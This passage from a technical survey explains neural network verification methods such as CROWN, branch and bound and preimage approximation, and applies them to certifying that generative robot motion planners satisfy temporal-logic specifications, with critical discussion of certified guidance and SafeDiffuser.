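
A tighter approach bounds each neuron by linear functions of its input instead of by constants. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the best-known version, CROWN. It begins with limits $l$ and $u$ on the value $y$ that enters each ReLU. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU changes nothing, and if $u \le 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is exactly linear over the box. The neuron is unstable if $l < 0 < u$, and two lines then enclose it:

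$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

To bound the network's output from below, CROWN works backwards from the last layer. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. CROWN replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the values entering those neurons, and hence in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution for every layer gives a bound in terms of the latent input alone,

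$$G(z) \ge a \cdot z + c \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the box}.$$

If the box has centre $z_0$ and half-width $r$ in every coordinate, the smallest value of the right-hand side is $a\cdot z_0 + c - r\sum_i |a_i|$. The lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, so the verifier must first bound each earlier layer, for example by running the same procedure with that layer's neurons as the outputs.

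In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is always active and equals $z+1$. The second is unstable, with $l=-r$ and $u=r$. It enters with a negative weight, so the verifier uses its upper line, $\tfrac12(z-1+r)$:

$$G(z) \;\ge\; (z+1) - \tfrac12(z - 1 + r) \;=\; \tfrac12 z + \tfrac32 - \tfrac12 r .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $z = 1-r$, where it equals $2-r$. Linear relaxation therefore certifies $r = 0.6$, twice the radius that interval propagation reached. No larger interval centred at 1 can be certified, because it would include inputs below 0.4, which violate the specification. If $z$ is standard normal, the probability of the certified interval rises from 14.5% to 29.0%, while the whole satisfying set has probability 34.5%.

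The relaxation is exact in this example but usually isn't. On the interval from −1.5 to 3, both neurons are unstable and the true minimum of $G$ is 0. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −2. Linear relaxation gives −0.5 if the first neuron's lower line has slope 1, and −0.22 with the best slope, 4/9. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent and the proof still holds. This method is called α-CROWN.

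Zhang and colleagues also derived enclosing lines for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan functions. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, their method produced a certified bound in about a minute on one processor core. It still worked only on networks that pass data straight from one layer to the next, and researchers had to work out the bounds by hand for each new architecture.

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this work with a software library, auto_LiRPA. It represents a model as a graph of elementary operations and has a rule for propagating linear bounds through each one, much as machine learning software has a rule for differentiating each operation. When several paths through the graph lead back to the same node, the library adds their coefficients. In the denoising example above, 1 and −0.5 would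 add up to the correct coefficient, 0.5. Xu and colleagues proved that the bounds are sound on any such graph if the rule for each operation is valid.

The library can compute bounds forward or backward. Forward mode bounds every node with a pair of linear functions of the input. It stores one coefficient per latent coordinate, so it suits generators with short latent vectors. Backward mode starts at the output and stores one coefficient per output coordinate, so it needs little memory when the output is a single robustness value.

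### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval propagation and linear relaxation are incomplete. When the lower bound falls short of the specification, the network may violate it, or the bound may be loose. A complete method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time.

Complete methods exist for ReLU networks because such a network is made of finitely many linear pieces. Fixing every unstable neuron as active or inactive selects one piece, on which the problem is easy. But $n$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2018 that the complete solver Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest input change that altered one decision of a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.

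Modern tools use branch and bound, which combines the two approaches. They compute a quick bound first and split the problem only if that bound is inconclusive. In the example, interval propagation on the interval from 0.4 to 1.6 gives a lower bound of 0.8, which is too low to prove the statement. If the tool splits the interval at 1, the second neuron is always inactive on the left half, and the bound there is $1.4 - 0 = 1.4$. On the right half, the bound is $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$. Together these two bounds prove the statement. A tool can split the range of an input, as here, or split on the sign of a neuron, and in this small network the two are equivalent.

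The same collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu, show how much faster complete verification has become. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

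### Earlier work on generative networks

Most verification research is about whether a small change to an image can alter the label a classifier gives it. Generative networks with a normally distributed latent input $z$ raise a different problem, because $z$ is unbounded. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* that such a network can produce garbage when $z$ takes extreme values, so a guarantee that covers every possible $z$ is usually unattainable. They aimed instead to bound the probability that the output violates the specification.

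Their method first restricts $z$ to a box. Let $v(z)$ be a quantity that is positive when the output breaks the rule. Inside the box, a relaxation based on Lagrangian duality provides a linear upper bound $v(z) \le g + \nu\cdot z$. A linear function of a standard normal vector is itself normal, so the probability that this bound is positive has a simple formula, and

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\lVert \nu \rVert}\right) + \Pr(z \text{ outside the box}).$$

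The earlier toy planner's closest approach to the wall is $2.25 + 0.5z$ metres, so its violation of the one-metre rule is $v(z) = -1.25 - 0.5z$. The first term is $\Phi(-2.5)$, or 0.62%, which equals the true violation rate. A box from −5 to 5 adds less than one in a million.

The second term is harder to control in more dimensions. For the 34 latent inputs of a 17-state planar route, a box that extends three standard deviations in each direction leaves out 8.8% of the probability. A larger box leaves out less but makes the relaxation looser. Since any bounded box leaves out some probability, the formula can never prove that outputs satisfy the specification with probability one. It measures how unreliable the unmodified model can be but does not make the model reliable.

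Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a small model with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained to complete curves of cumulative distribution functions. These curves never fall from left to right, and the certified limits, which held with probability at least 99%, rose as expected.

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to families of input distributions and to networks with random layers. In principle that covers a DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, but the basic theorem requires each layer's output to be bounded and would need relaxing for normal noise, which is unbounded. On a test of whether an image classifier with random layers recognises unfamiliar images, the guaranteed score rose from 0% to 29%, still below the 50% that random guessing would score.

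#### Lines through latent space

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certified much larger generators by considering only a line segment between two latent points. Their generators produce faces, and such a segment might turn a head from left to right. A ReLU layer bends a segment wherever a neuron changes sign, so the outputs form a chain of shorter segments that can be computed exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, so their verifier, ApproxLine, replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the rest exact.

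Each piece has a share of the probability, and these shares give guaranteed limits on how often a property holds. In the worked example, a box with 60% of the probability lies entirely inside the allowed region, and the only other piece, a segment, crosses the region's border. The property therefore holds with probability at least 60%.

ApproxLine bounded the average probability that a facial attribute stayed the same along the segment, for a generator with 74,128 neurons joined to an attribute-recognition network. The upper and lower limits were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds. Exact computation often ran out of memory. Sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute, even though its bounds held with only 99.99% confidence.

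The faster methods based on convex sets proved nothing in these experiments. A convex set that contains two faces also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is not a face. Planners have a similar problem, because the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right runs through the obstacle. A verifier is therefore more likely to succeed on a latent box whose routes all pass on the same side.

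Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) developed the approach further as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies along latent segments, after adjusting the generator so that each direction changes one visual property continuously. However, certifying a segment does not certify a planner's random output, because a segment has probability zero under the normal distribution in a latent space with two or more dimensions.

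#### Generators as specifications for perception

Other researchers used a generator to describe the images a vision system might receive, because nobody can write a formula for "all pictures of this road". Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a generator that takes a car's distance and angle to a lane marking and draws a 16 × 16 pixel image. They connected it to a network that estimates the distance from the image, and divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. For each cell, a solver tried to prove that the estimate was always within 0.25 m of the true distance, and returned a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

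In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) apply a similar construction to driving controllers. They divide the latent space into regions based on the control action that the images in each region require. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check that the controller outputs a suitable action throughout each region.

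In both cases the proof is about generated images, and it applies to real images only as far as the generator is faithful to them. Planning doesn't have this particular limitation, because the generator itself runs on the robot and its outputs are the plans the proof needs to cover.

### Working backwards from the allowed outputs

The methods so far test a proposed region. Preimage approximation instead estimates the set of inputs that lead to an allowed output. For a planner, this is the satisfying set, and the useful estimate is an under-approximation, a region that lies entirely inside the set.

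*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) obtains such regions from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. If $G(z) \ge a\cdot z + c$ throughout a box, then every point of the box with $a \cdot z + c \ge 1.4$ satisfies the specification $G(z) \ge 1.4$. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation over the interval from 0 to 2 gives $G(z) \ge \tfrac12 z + 1$. This bound has a minimum of 1, so ordinary verification of the whole interval fails, but the bound still certifies the part from 0.8 to 2. The function $G$ is linear on each side of 1, so splitting the interval there makes the bounds exact and extends the certified part down to 0.4, the true boundary. This split raises the certified latent probability from 18.9% to 32.2%.

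The method repeats such splits and can stop at any time with a valid answer. *PREMAP* (2024) adds over-approximations, which contain the whole preimage, and represents both kinds of approximation as collections of non-overlapping polytopes (regions with flat sides). The inner and outer regions can then give lower and upper bounds on the probability that a planner's output satisfies the specification.

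These methods are designed to cover as much volume as possible, but a planner needs regions with high latent probability, and in many dimensions a region with large volume can have low probability. Boxes are also easier to sample from than polytopes, because each coordinate of a normal vector can be drawn separately within a box, whereas the slanted sides of a polytope make the coordinates depend on one another. Certified guidance uses boxes, which a separate search places and enlarges.

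### How far verifiers scale

Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2025 competition had converged on combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The table shows the share of instances for which the winner, α,β-CROWN, found either a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
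| Image generator (cGAN) | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 100% |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 4,000 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,000 | 138 million | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% |

Neither the number of parameters nor the number of inputs predicts difficulty well. The vision transformer is roughly a thousandth the size of the largest image generator but much harder to verify, partly because its attention layers contain operations more complicated than a ReLU. The VGG16 result, which looks the most impressive, covers only 18 instances, some of which change a single pixel. The last three rows somewhat understate the tool's abilities because its developers, who proposed those benchmarks, had removed instances that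 a basic relaxation could already prove.

The image generator is the closest match to a GAN planner. It generates a camera image from a distance to a vehicle and four random numbers. The property to verify is that a second network's estimate of the distance, computed from the image, is close to the input distance. Three tools solved all 21 instances, with nine proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, each instance restricts the inputs to small ranges. A planner needs ranges that cover a useful share of the latent probability, and wider ranges make more neurons unstable.

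A benchmark of safety certificates for control systems is a better test of how verifiers handle large input regions, because it requires a proof over an entire bounded state space. Its networks have only two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, while the third-placed tool solved eight.

Diffusion and flow planners are even harder to bound. Their latent vector is as long as the trajectory, and halving the range of every coordinate in the earlier example's 34-number latent input would create about 17 billion smaller boxes. Splitting on neurons avoids creating those boxes, but the verifier must still carry its bounds through every denoising step. A six-step sampler is in effect a network six times as deep as the trained network.

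## Certified guidance: sampling only from verified latent regions

Once a verifier proves that every latent input in a box gives a compliant trajectory, a planner can guarantee compliance by drawing its latent inputs only from that box. Giacomarra and colleagues call this certified guidance. Their algorithm finds several such boxes, combines them into one certified region, and samples from the original latent distribution restricted to that region, without changing the generator. To their knowledge, it was the first method to use neural network verification to certify that a generative model satisfies temporal logic formulas.

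### The two requirements

Given a generator $G$, a latent density $p$ and a formula $\varphi$, the task is to find a new latent density $p_\varphi$ with two properties. The first is that the planner satisfies the formula with probability one when it draws $z$ from $p_\varphi$. The second is that the latent inputs it keeps have the same relative likelihood as before:

$$\frac{p_\varphi(z_1)}{p_\varphi(z_2)} = \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)} \quad \text{for all } z_1, z_2 \text{ in the support of } p_\varphi.$$

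Restricting $p$ to a certified region $B$ meets both. Suppose $B$ lies inside the satisfying set and has positive probability $p(B)$. Define $p_\varphi(z) = p(z)/p(B)$ for $z$ in $B$ and zero elsewhere. Every input in $B$ leads to a compliant trajectory, so

$$\Pr_{z\sim p_\varphi}[G(z) \text{ satisfies } \varphi] = \int_B \frac{p(z)}{p(B)}\,dz = 1.$$

The second requirement holds because the constant $p(B)$ cancels in the ratio. Conversely, a density that keeps all the ratios must be a constant multiple of $p$ on its support, and since it integrates to one, that constant is one over the probability of the support. The only choice is therefore which region to keep.

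Neither requirement sets a minimum size for the region, so a single tiny box is a valid solution. The second requirement also applies to individual latent inputs, not to types of route. For example, the earlier vehicle passes an obstacle on the left or the right, with output $5z$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$ and collisions when $|z| < 0.1$. Suppose a verifier certifies the intervals from −2.1 to −0.1 and from 0.5 to 1.5, which have probabilities of 0.442 and 0.242. The certified planner then goes left 65% of the time, although the original planner and its training data were evenly split. Giacomarra and colleagues write that the second requirement ensures that the new distribution captures the original one, but this is true only within the certified region.

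### Building the region

The algorithm adapts a search from *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024), which computes a lower bound on the probability that a network with random weights behaves safely. Earlier methods tested boxes of a fixed size in the space of weights. This search instead enlarges each box until verification fails, keeps the last one that passed, and adds up the probability of all the boxes kept. Certified guidance searches over the latent input rather than the weights.

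Giacomarra and colleagues begin each round by drawing a latent input at random and improving it by gradient ascent on the STL robustness. This is ordinary gradient guidance, used here only to find a promising centre for a box. They then use the verifier to check a small box around that point, with a half-width of 0.01 in every latent coordinate. If the box passes, they widen it by 0.005 on every side and verify it again, until the verifier can no longer prove compliance or the box runs into one from an earlier round. (The published pseudocode repeats the loop's test after the loop ends, when it must fail, so one has to read it as keeping the last box that passed.) They run up to 20 rounds for a GAN and up to five for a diffusion model.

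They verify boxes with CROWN, a linear relaxation method, because interval propagation gave bounds too loose to be useful. They add operations to the generator that output 1 if the formula is satisfied and 0 if it is violated, and accept a box only if the lower bound on this output is 1. The proof depends only on this check, so a poor gradient search can waste time or produce an empty region, but it can't let a violating input into the region.

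They also tried widening the box by different amounts in different directions, following the robustness gradient. Batten and colleagues had found that a gradient-guided version of their search covered more of the safe set. For planners, gradient guidance was less effective than uniform growth, perhaps because it caused abrupt jumps in box size.

The coordinates of a standard normal vector are independent, so if box $B_i$ runs from $l_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$ in coordinate $j$, and there are $k$ coordinates, its probability is

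$$p(B_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \big(\Phi(u_{ij}) - \Phi(l_{ij})\big).$$

The sampler picks box $i$ with probability $p(B_i)/p(B)$ and then draws each coordinate from a normal distribution truncated to that box's interval. The result is a mixture of truncated normals, and every draw lands in the certified region at the first attempt. The boxes must not overlap, because the sampler could draw a point in the overlap from either box and would therefore draw it too often, which would break the second requirement.

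The two-neuron example from the discussion of verifiers shows the whole procedure. Its output rises from 0 at $z=-1$ to 2 at $z=1$ and is flat on both sides, and the specification requires an output of at least 1.4. Gradient ascent from $z=0.2$ stops near $z=1$. The box around 1 passes every test up to a half-width of 0.6, which gives the certified interval from 0.4 to 1.6. This interval has probability 0.290, which is 84% of the whole satisfying set's probability of 0.345.

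Suppose the next round starts at $z = 2.2$. The output is flat there, so the point does not move, and the new box grows until it almost touches the first one. This adds the interval from 1.605 to 2.795 and brings the coverage to 99%. But 16% of rounds start below −1, where there is no gradient to move the point, so the first box fails and the round adds no coverage.

Growing the first box takes 120 calls to the verifier, of which 119 succeed and one fails. Doubling the half-width until a box fails and then bisecting would reach the same size in about 13 calls. This would not weaken the proof, because the verifier would still check the final box.

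### Results on four tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using routes produced by a conventional planner, a probabilistic roadmap. The first two are the U-shaped maze and the left turn at the road intersection, where the training data also include right turns and routes straight ahead. In the third, a robot must avoid four obstacles on its way from a fixed start to a fixed destination and then stay there. In the fourth, a drone flying through a city in three dimensions is supposed to avoid buildings without climbing too high, but the published formula covers only the buildings.

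The GANs are Wasserstein GANs, a variant that trains more stably. The diffusion planners use six denoising steps and the deterministic DDIM sampler. The acceptance ratio in the table is the fraction of samples that satisfied the formula. The last three columns give the average log-density of the latent inputs under the original distribution, which is the published total divided by the number of samples, 200. "Compliant" refers to unguided samples that satisfied the formula.

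| Planner and task | Accepted, unguided | Accepted, guided | Accepted, certified | Log-density, compliant | Log-density, guided | Log-density, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, maze | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −33.6 | −44.8 | −35.3 |
| GAN, intersection | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −44.5 | −47.2 | −41.5 |
| GAN, obstacles | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −20.2 | −21.2 | −18.7 |
| GAN, city | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −42.5 | −70.8 | −47.3 |
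| Diffusion, maze | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 | −44.3 | −44.5 | −49.1 |
| Diffusion, intersection | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −42.3 | −42.3 | −43.5 |
| Diffusion, obstacles | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −39.4 | −38.4 | −42.6 |

The certified planners satisfy the specification every time, as the proof guarantees. The diffusion rows are not directly comparable with the GAN rows, because the diffusion planners generated shorter routes and had to meet weaker formulas. Giacomarra and colleagues relaxed these formulas so that gradient guidance could reach positive robustness at all.

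Giacomarra and colleagues report densities to check whether the certified samples still represent the original model. Gradient guidance can drift into latent inputs that the model would almost never draw. In the city task, the guided inputs have a typical density about two trillion times lower than that of the compliant unguided ones. The certified GAN planners stay closer to ordinary inputs. The paper concludes that certified samples are at least as likely as guided ones, but its figures support this only for the four GANs. For all three diffusion planners, the certified samples are less likely.

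A high density is weak evidence of a good fit. The normal density is highest at the origin, so a planner that always used $z = 0$ would score higher than every entry in its row, yet it would produce only one route. The measure depends on where the samples lie and does not capture how varied they are. The evidence for variety is a set of plots, which the team interprets as showing good variability for the GANs.

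#### Computing time

The offline cost comes almost entirely from verification, as finding a box's centre takes less than 10 seconds.

| Operation | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 compliant samples from the unguided model | 3 s | 15 s |
| 200 compliant samples by gradient guidance | 20 min | 60 min |
| 200 samples from the certified planner | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| One call to the verifier | 2 min | 120 min |

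Growing a box to a half-width of just 0.05 takes ten calls, including the final failed one. That is 20 minutes for a GAN and 20 hours for a diffusion planner. Different boxes can grow in parallel, with a check for overlaps at the end, but the steps within each box must run one after another.

Giacomarra and colleagues could not run the city task with a diffusion planner. Its latent vector would have contained 90 numbers, and six denoising steps were too few for a well-behaved model in three dimensions. They say that verification time grows exponentially with the model's complexity and latent dimension, but they give no measurements at intermediate sizes to establish the rate.

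The deterministic sampler that makes verification feasible may cause some of the violations. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) analysed both samplers on data from several normally distributed clusters. They proved that after a certain point in denoising, a DDIM sample can get stuck on the line between the two nearest clusters, while the fresh noise in DDPM helps samples escape. For a planner, that line may run through an obstacle. Adding some random steps to DDIM reduced the problem, but each one would give the verifier another noise vector to cover.

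### Comparison with rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is much simpler and also never releases a trajectory that violates the formula. It draws a trajectory from the original planner, computes its robustness, and discards it if it fails. Checking a finished trajectory takes a handful of comparisons per time step and no neural network verification.

Rejection sampling solves the problem as Giacomarra and colleagues state it. The latent inputs behind the accepted trajectories follow the original distribution restricted to the whole satisfying set, so they comply with probability one and keep their relative likelihoods. The accepted trajectories therefore follow the conditional law, which is the model's output distribution restricted to satisfying outputs and rescaled. Certified guidance samples from a smaller region and generally misses part of this distribution. Giacomarra and colleagues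 dismiss rejection sampling as inefficient, but they are discussing a different use of it, drawing latent inputs until one lands in the certified region.

The published timings allow a direct comparison, because the first row of the table above is rejection sampling. For GANs it takes 3 seconds to produce 200 compliant trajectories, 400 times faster than gradient guidance. The certified planner takes 0.5 seconds, so it saves 2.5 seconds per 200 samples, or 12.5 milliseconds each. A single two-minute call to the verifier pays for itself after

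$$\frac{120}{0.0125} = 9{,}600 \text{ samples}.$$

Even if each of 20 boxes needed only one successful call and one failed one, the planner would have to produce 384,000 trajectories from the one starting position for which the boxes are valid before it saved as much time as the calls took. With diffusion, certified guidance saves 65 milliseconds per sample, so making up the time spent on one call takes about 111,000 samples. On these benchmarks, speed is therefore a poor reason to choose certified guidance unless the same planning problem recurs very often.

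Certified guidance has a fixed sampling time because it needs exactly one draw, whereas rejection sampling has no upper limit. In the maze, where 8% of samples comply, rejection sampling takes 12.5 draws on average, but the chance that $n$ draws all fail is $0.92^n$. A robot that had time for only four draws would have no plan 72% of the time. This matters less with a longer deadline, since the chance of failure drops below one in a million after 166 draws, which take about a third of a second at the roughly 2 milliseconds per draw that the timings imply. A GPU could also generate many draws at once. The robot still needs a safe fallback, such as staying where it is, in case every draw fails.

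The case for certified guidance is stronger when compliance is rare. If one sample in a million satisfied the formula, rejection sampling would need more than half an hour per trajectory. A gradient search might find a compliant input quickly, and a certified box around it would then supply as many more as needed. However, one could also repeat the gradient search for each trajectory and check the result without certifying a box, which took about 6 seconds per trajectory for the GANs. None of the seven planners tested had an acceptance ratio below 0.08, so the experiments do not cover the cases where certification would help most.

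Certified guidance can prove, before the robot moves, that every latent input in a region produces a compliant output, which rejection sampling cannot do. The proof holds however a later program chooses among those inputs, so an engineer could search a certified region for the shortest route, or let another network select the latent input, without checking the formula again. The proof also shows before deployment that the planner can produce some compliant outputs. These benefits apply mostly when the environment is fixed. If someone moves an obstacle, rejection sampling needs only the new formula, while certified guidance has to verify its regions again.

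### How much of the satisfying set remains

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per latent dimension, so it shrinks very quickly as dimensions are added. Giacomarra and colleagues set the GAN's latent dimension to match the trajectory length, which is 24 in the maze. The table gives the probability of a box centred on the origin, where a box of a given size is most probable.

| Half-width | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 24 dimensions |
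|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | $4\times10^{-9}$ | $4\times10^{-51}$ |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-34}$ |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.042 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.010 |

The first row shows the algorithm's starting box size. With a half-width of 0.05, even 20 disjoint boxes would hold less than $10^{-32}$ of the latent probability. Batten and colleagues had warned that small boxes in high dimensions lead to "minuscule" bounds. To hold 1% of the probability in 24 dimensions, a box needs a half-width of about 1.36. At 0.005 per step and two minutes per call, reaching that size would take nine hours, assuming the bounds stayed tight enough to pass.

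The loss of variety is smaller than the probability suggests, though. Within a box of half-width 0.05, each coordinate varies about 35 times less than under the normal distribution. If the generator were roughly linear, the routes would also be about 35 times less spread out, which is a severe loss but far smaller than a factor of $10^{34}$. A generator whose output changes steeply with its input would lose less.

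Giacomarra and colleagues do not report $p(B)$, the probability of their certified regions. Their algorithm must compute it, because the box probabilities determine how often the sampler uses each box. They also omit the final box sizes and the number of boxes that remained, and say only that the method considers "a small subset of the support". Dividing $p(B)$ by the original planner's acceptance ratio would estimate the share of the satisfying set that the regions cover, with almost no extra computation.

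In work on preimage approximation, this share is the main result. *PREMAP* reports covering about 95% of the target volume for a small parking network with four polytopes in about a second, and 91% for a set of collision-avoidance networks with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds. For a larger controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, covering 75% took between 211 and 677 polytopes and up to ten minutes, depending on the size of the input region. All these networks have few inputs, and the shares measure volume, so they do not predict results for a planner's latent space.

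*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) defines the problem as finding disjoint boxes that lie inside the satisfying set and contain at least a chosen fraction $c$ of its volume. A relaxed version requires this coverage only with a chosen probability. Certified guidance could adopt a similar third requirement, $p(B)/P(\varphi) \ge c$, which measures coverage by probability instead of volume. This would rule out solutions consisting of one tiny box.

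#### Lost modes

If the rule covers the lines between sampled positions, all paths generated from a certified box go around an obstacle the same way, because the generator is continuous. A region of 20 boxes can therefore preserve at most 20 distinct ways through an environment, and the five boxes of a diffusion planner can preserve at most five.

In practice, five searches may yield fewer than five boxes, because a new box that overlaps an old one adds nothing. Giacomarra and colleagues report that for diffusion planners, the gradient search tended to end in the same regions repeatedly.

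The sampling weights can remove further modes. Suppose one box holds routes to the left and has a half-width of 0.05, while another holds routes to the right and has a half-width of 0.045. If their centres are equally far from the origin in 24 dimensions, the left box has about $(0.05/0.045)^{24} \approx 12.5$ times the probability of the right one. The planner goes left 93% of the time because the left box passed one more round of verification. If the right box had been verified only to a half-width of 0.04, the ratio would be above 200.

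The second requirement forces this imbalance, since equal weights for the two boxes would change the relative likelihood of their inputs. Anyone who wants both routes used regularly would do better to apply that requirement only within each box. The first requirement would still hold, because every input in either box is compliant.

A shorter latent vector would ease both problems, though the generator might then imitate the training routes less well. In four dimensions, a box of half-width 0.6 around the origin holds 4% of the probability. GANs can use a shorter vector, but diffusion and flow planners that work directly on trajectories cannot.

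### Later work

Giacomarra and Cairoli returned to latent search in 2026 with new co-authors, but left out the verifier. Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, generate dangerous traffic scenes for testing self-driving cars. Their formulas can refer to spatial relations between road users, such as a fast vehicle coming close to a cyclist. The diffusion model generates the paths of all road users together, in 100 deterministic denoising steps instead of six. The search maximises

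$$\rho(G(z)) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages the unlikely inputs that plain guidance had reached in the city task.

The share of scenes that satisfied the formula rose from 13.6% without guidance to 100% with it. The algorithm checks the robustness at the end of each gradient search and starts again from a fresh input if the formula is still false. It therefore combines guidance with rejection, and some searches may have failed despite the 100% result. This is adequate for creating test scenes, where a failed search only wastes time.

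No later work appears to have certified a larger diffusion planner in this way. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, consider direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable, so they instead verify a small controller that follows the plans.

In *Latent Barrier Steering*, Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026) also use a safe set in latent space but do not verify any part of it. They train a flow-matching planner with an extra low-dimensional latent input that selects the type of route, and arrange this input's space so that nearby inputs give similar routes. When a new obstacle blocks the planned route, they move the input in the direction that increases the smallest safety margin along the route. They prove that the input reaches the safe set in finite time if, among other conditions, the margin's gradient never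 vanishes at an unsafe input. The flat regions that trap gradient guidance violate this condition.

A latent input of this kind might suit certified guidance better than a vector with as many entries as the trajectory. In two dimensions, a box of half-width 0.6 around the origin holds 20% of the probability. However, a certificate would apply only to the fixed noise used for the rest of the generation. Zhang, Li and da Silva use steering to reduce the violation, without requiring it to reach the safe set. A second stage then corrects individual positions along the route.

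## SafeDiffuser: barrier conditions on each denoising step

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a formal guarantee for diffusion planners. The method uses an inequality from control theory to correct the unfinished plan after every denoising step. It accepts any noise, whereas certified guidance chooses the noise to make the planner comply. SafeDiffuser's main attraction is that it doesn't require bounds on the neural network's outputs, because the correction applies to whatever the network produces.

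### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function converts a rule about where a robot may be into a limit on how it may move. Let $b(x)$ be a smooth function that is positive in the allowed region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The robot moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, such as acceleration and steering. Then $b$ is a control barrier function if at every allowed state some available input satisfies

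$$\nabla b(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(b(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin $b$ changes, so the inequality limits how fast the robot may use up its margin.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 1 m away. Its margin $b$ is the distance minus 1, and the simplest choice of $\alpha$ is linear, $\alpha(b) = ab$. With $a = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 5 m from the wall, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, and not at all when it is 1 m away.

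A system can leave the allowed region only if its margin falls through zero, and the inequality prevents the margin from falling when it is at zero. Nagumo proved in 1942 that this condition at the boundary is enough to keep a continuously moving system inside the region, provided its motion is regular enough. Control theorists call such a region forward invariant.

Engineers usually apply the inequality as a filter. An ordinary controller proposes an input, and a quadratic program finds the nearest input that satisfies the inequality by minimising squared distance under linear constraints. If the proposed input already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

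### Denoising as a controllable motion

Xiao and colleagues apply the same filter in denoising time. The moving object is now a state of the unfinished plan, and the clock runs from pure noise to the finished trajectory. Let $s$ be one state of the plan, $s'$ the position to which the next denoising step would take it, and $\Delta$ the length of the step. The method replaces the sampler's velocity $(s'-s)/\Delta$ with the solution $\nu$ of

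$$\min_{\nu}\; \Big\lVert \nu - \frac{s'-s}{\Delta} \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(s)\cdot \nu + a\,b(s) \ge 0,$$

and moves the state by $\Delta\nu$. One program handles all the states of the plan together.

For example, let the rule be $s \ge 0$ for a single coordinate, so that $b(s)=s$, and take $a = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 1$. A state at −0.4 must then move up by at least 0.2. If the sampler would move it up by only 0.05, the correction increases the move to 0.2, which brings the state to −0.2. A move of 0.3 already meets the requirement, so the correction doesn't change it.

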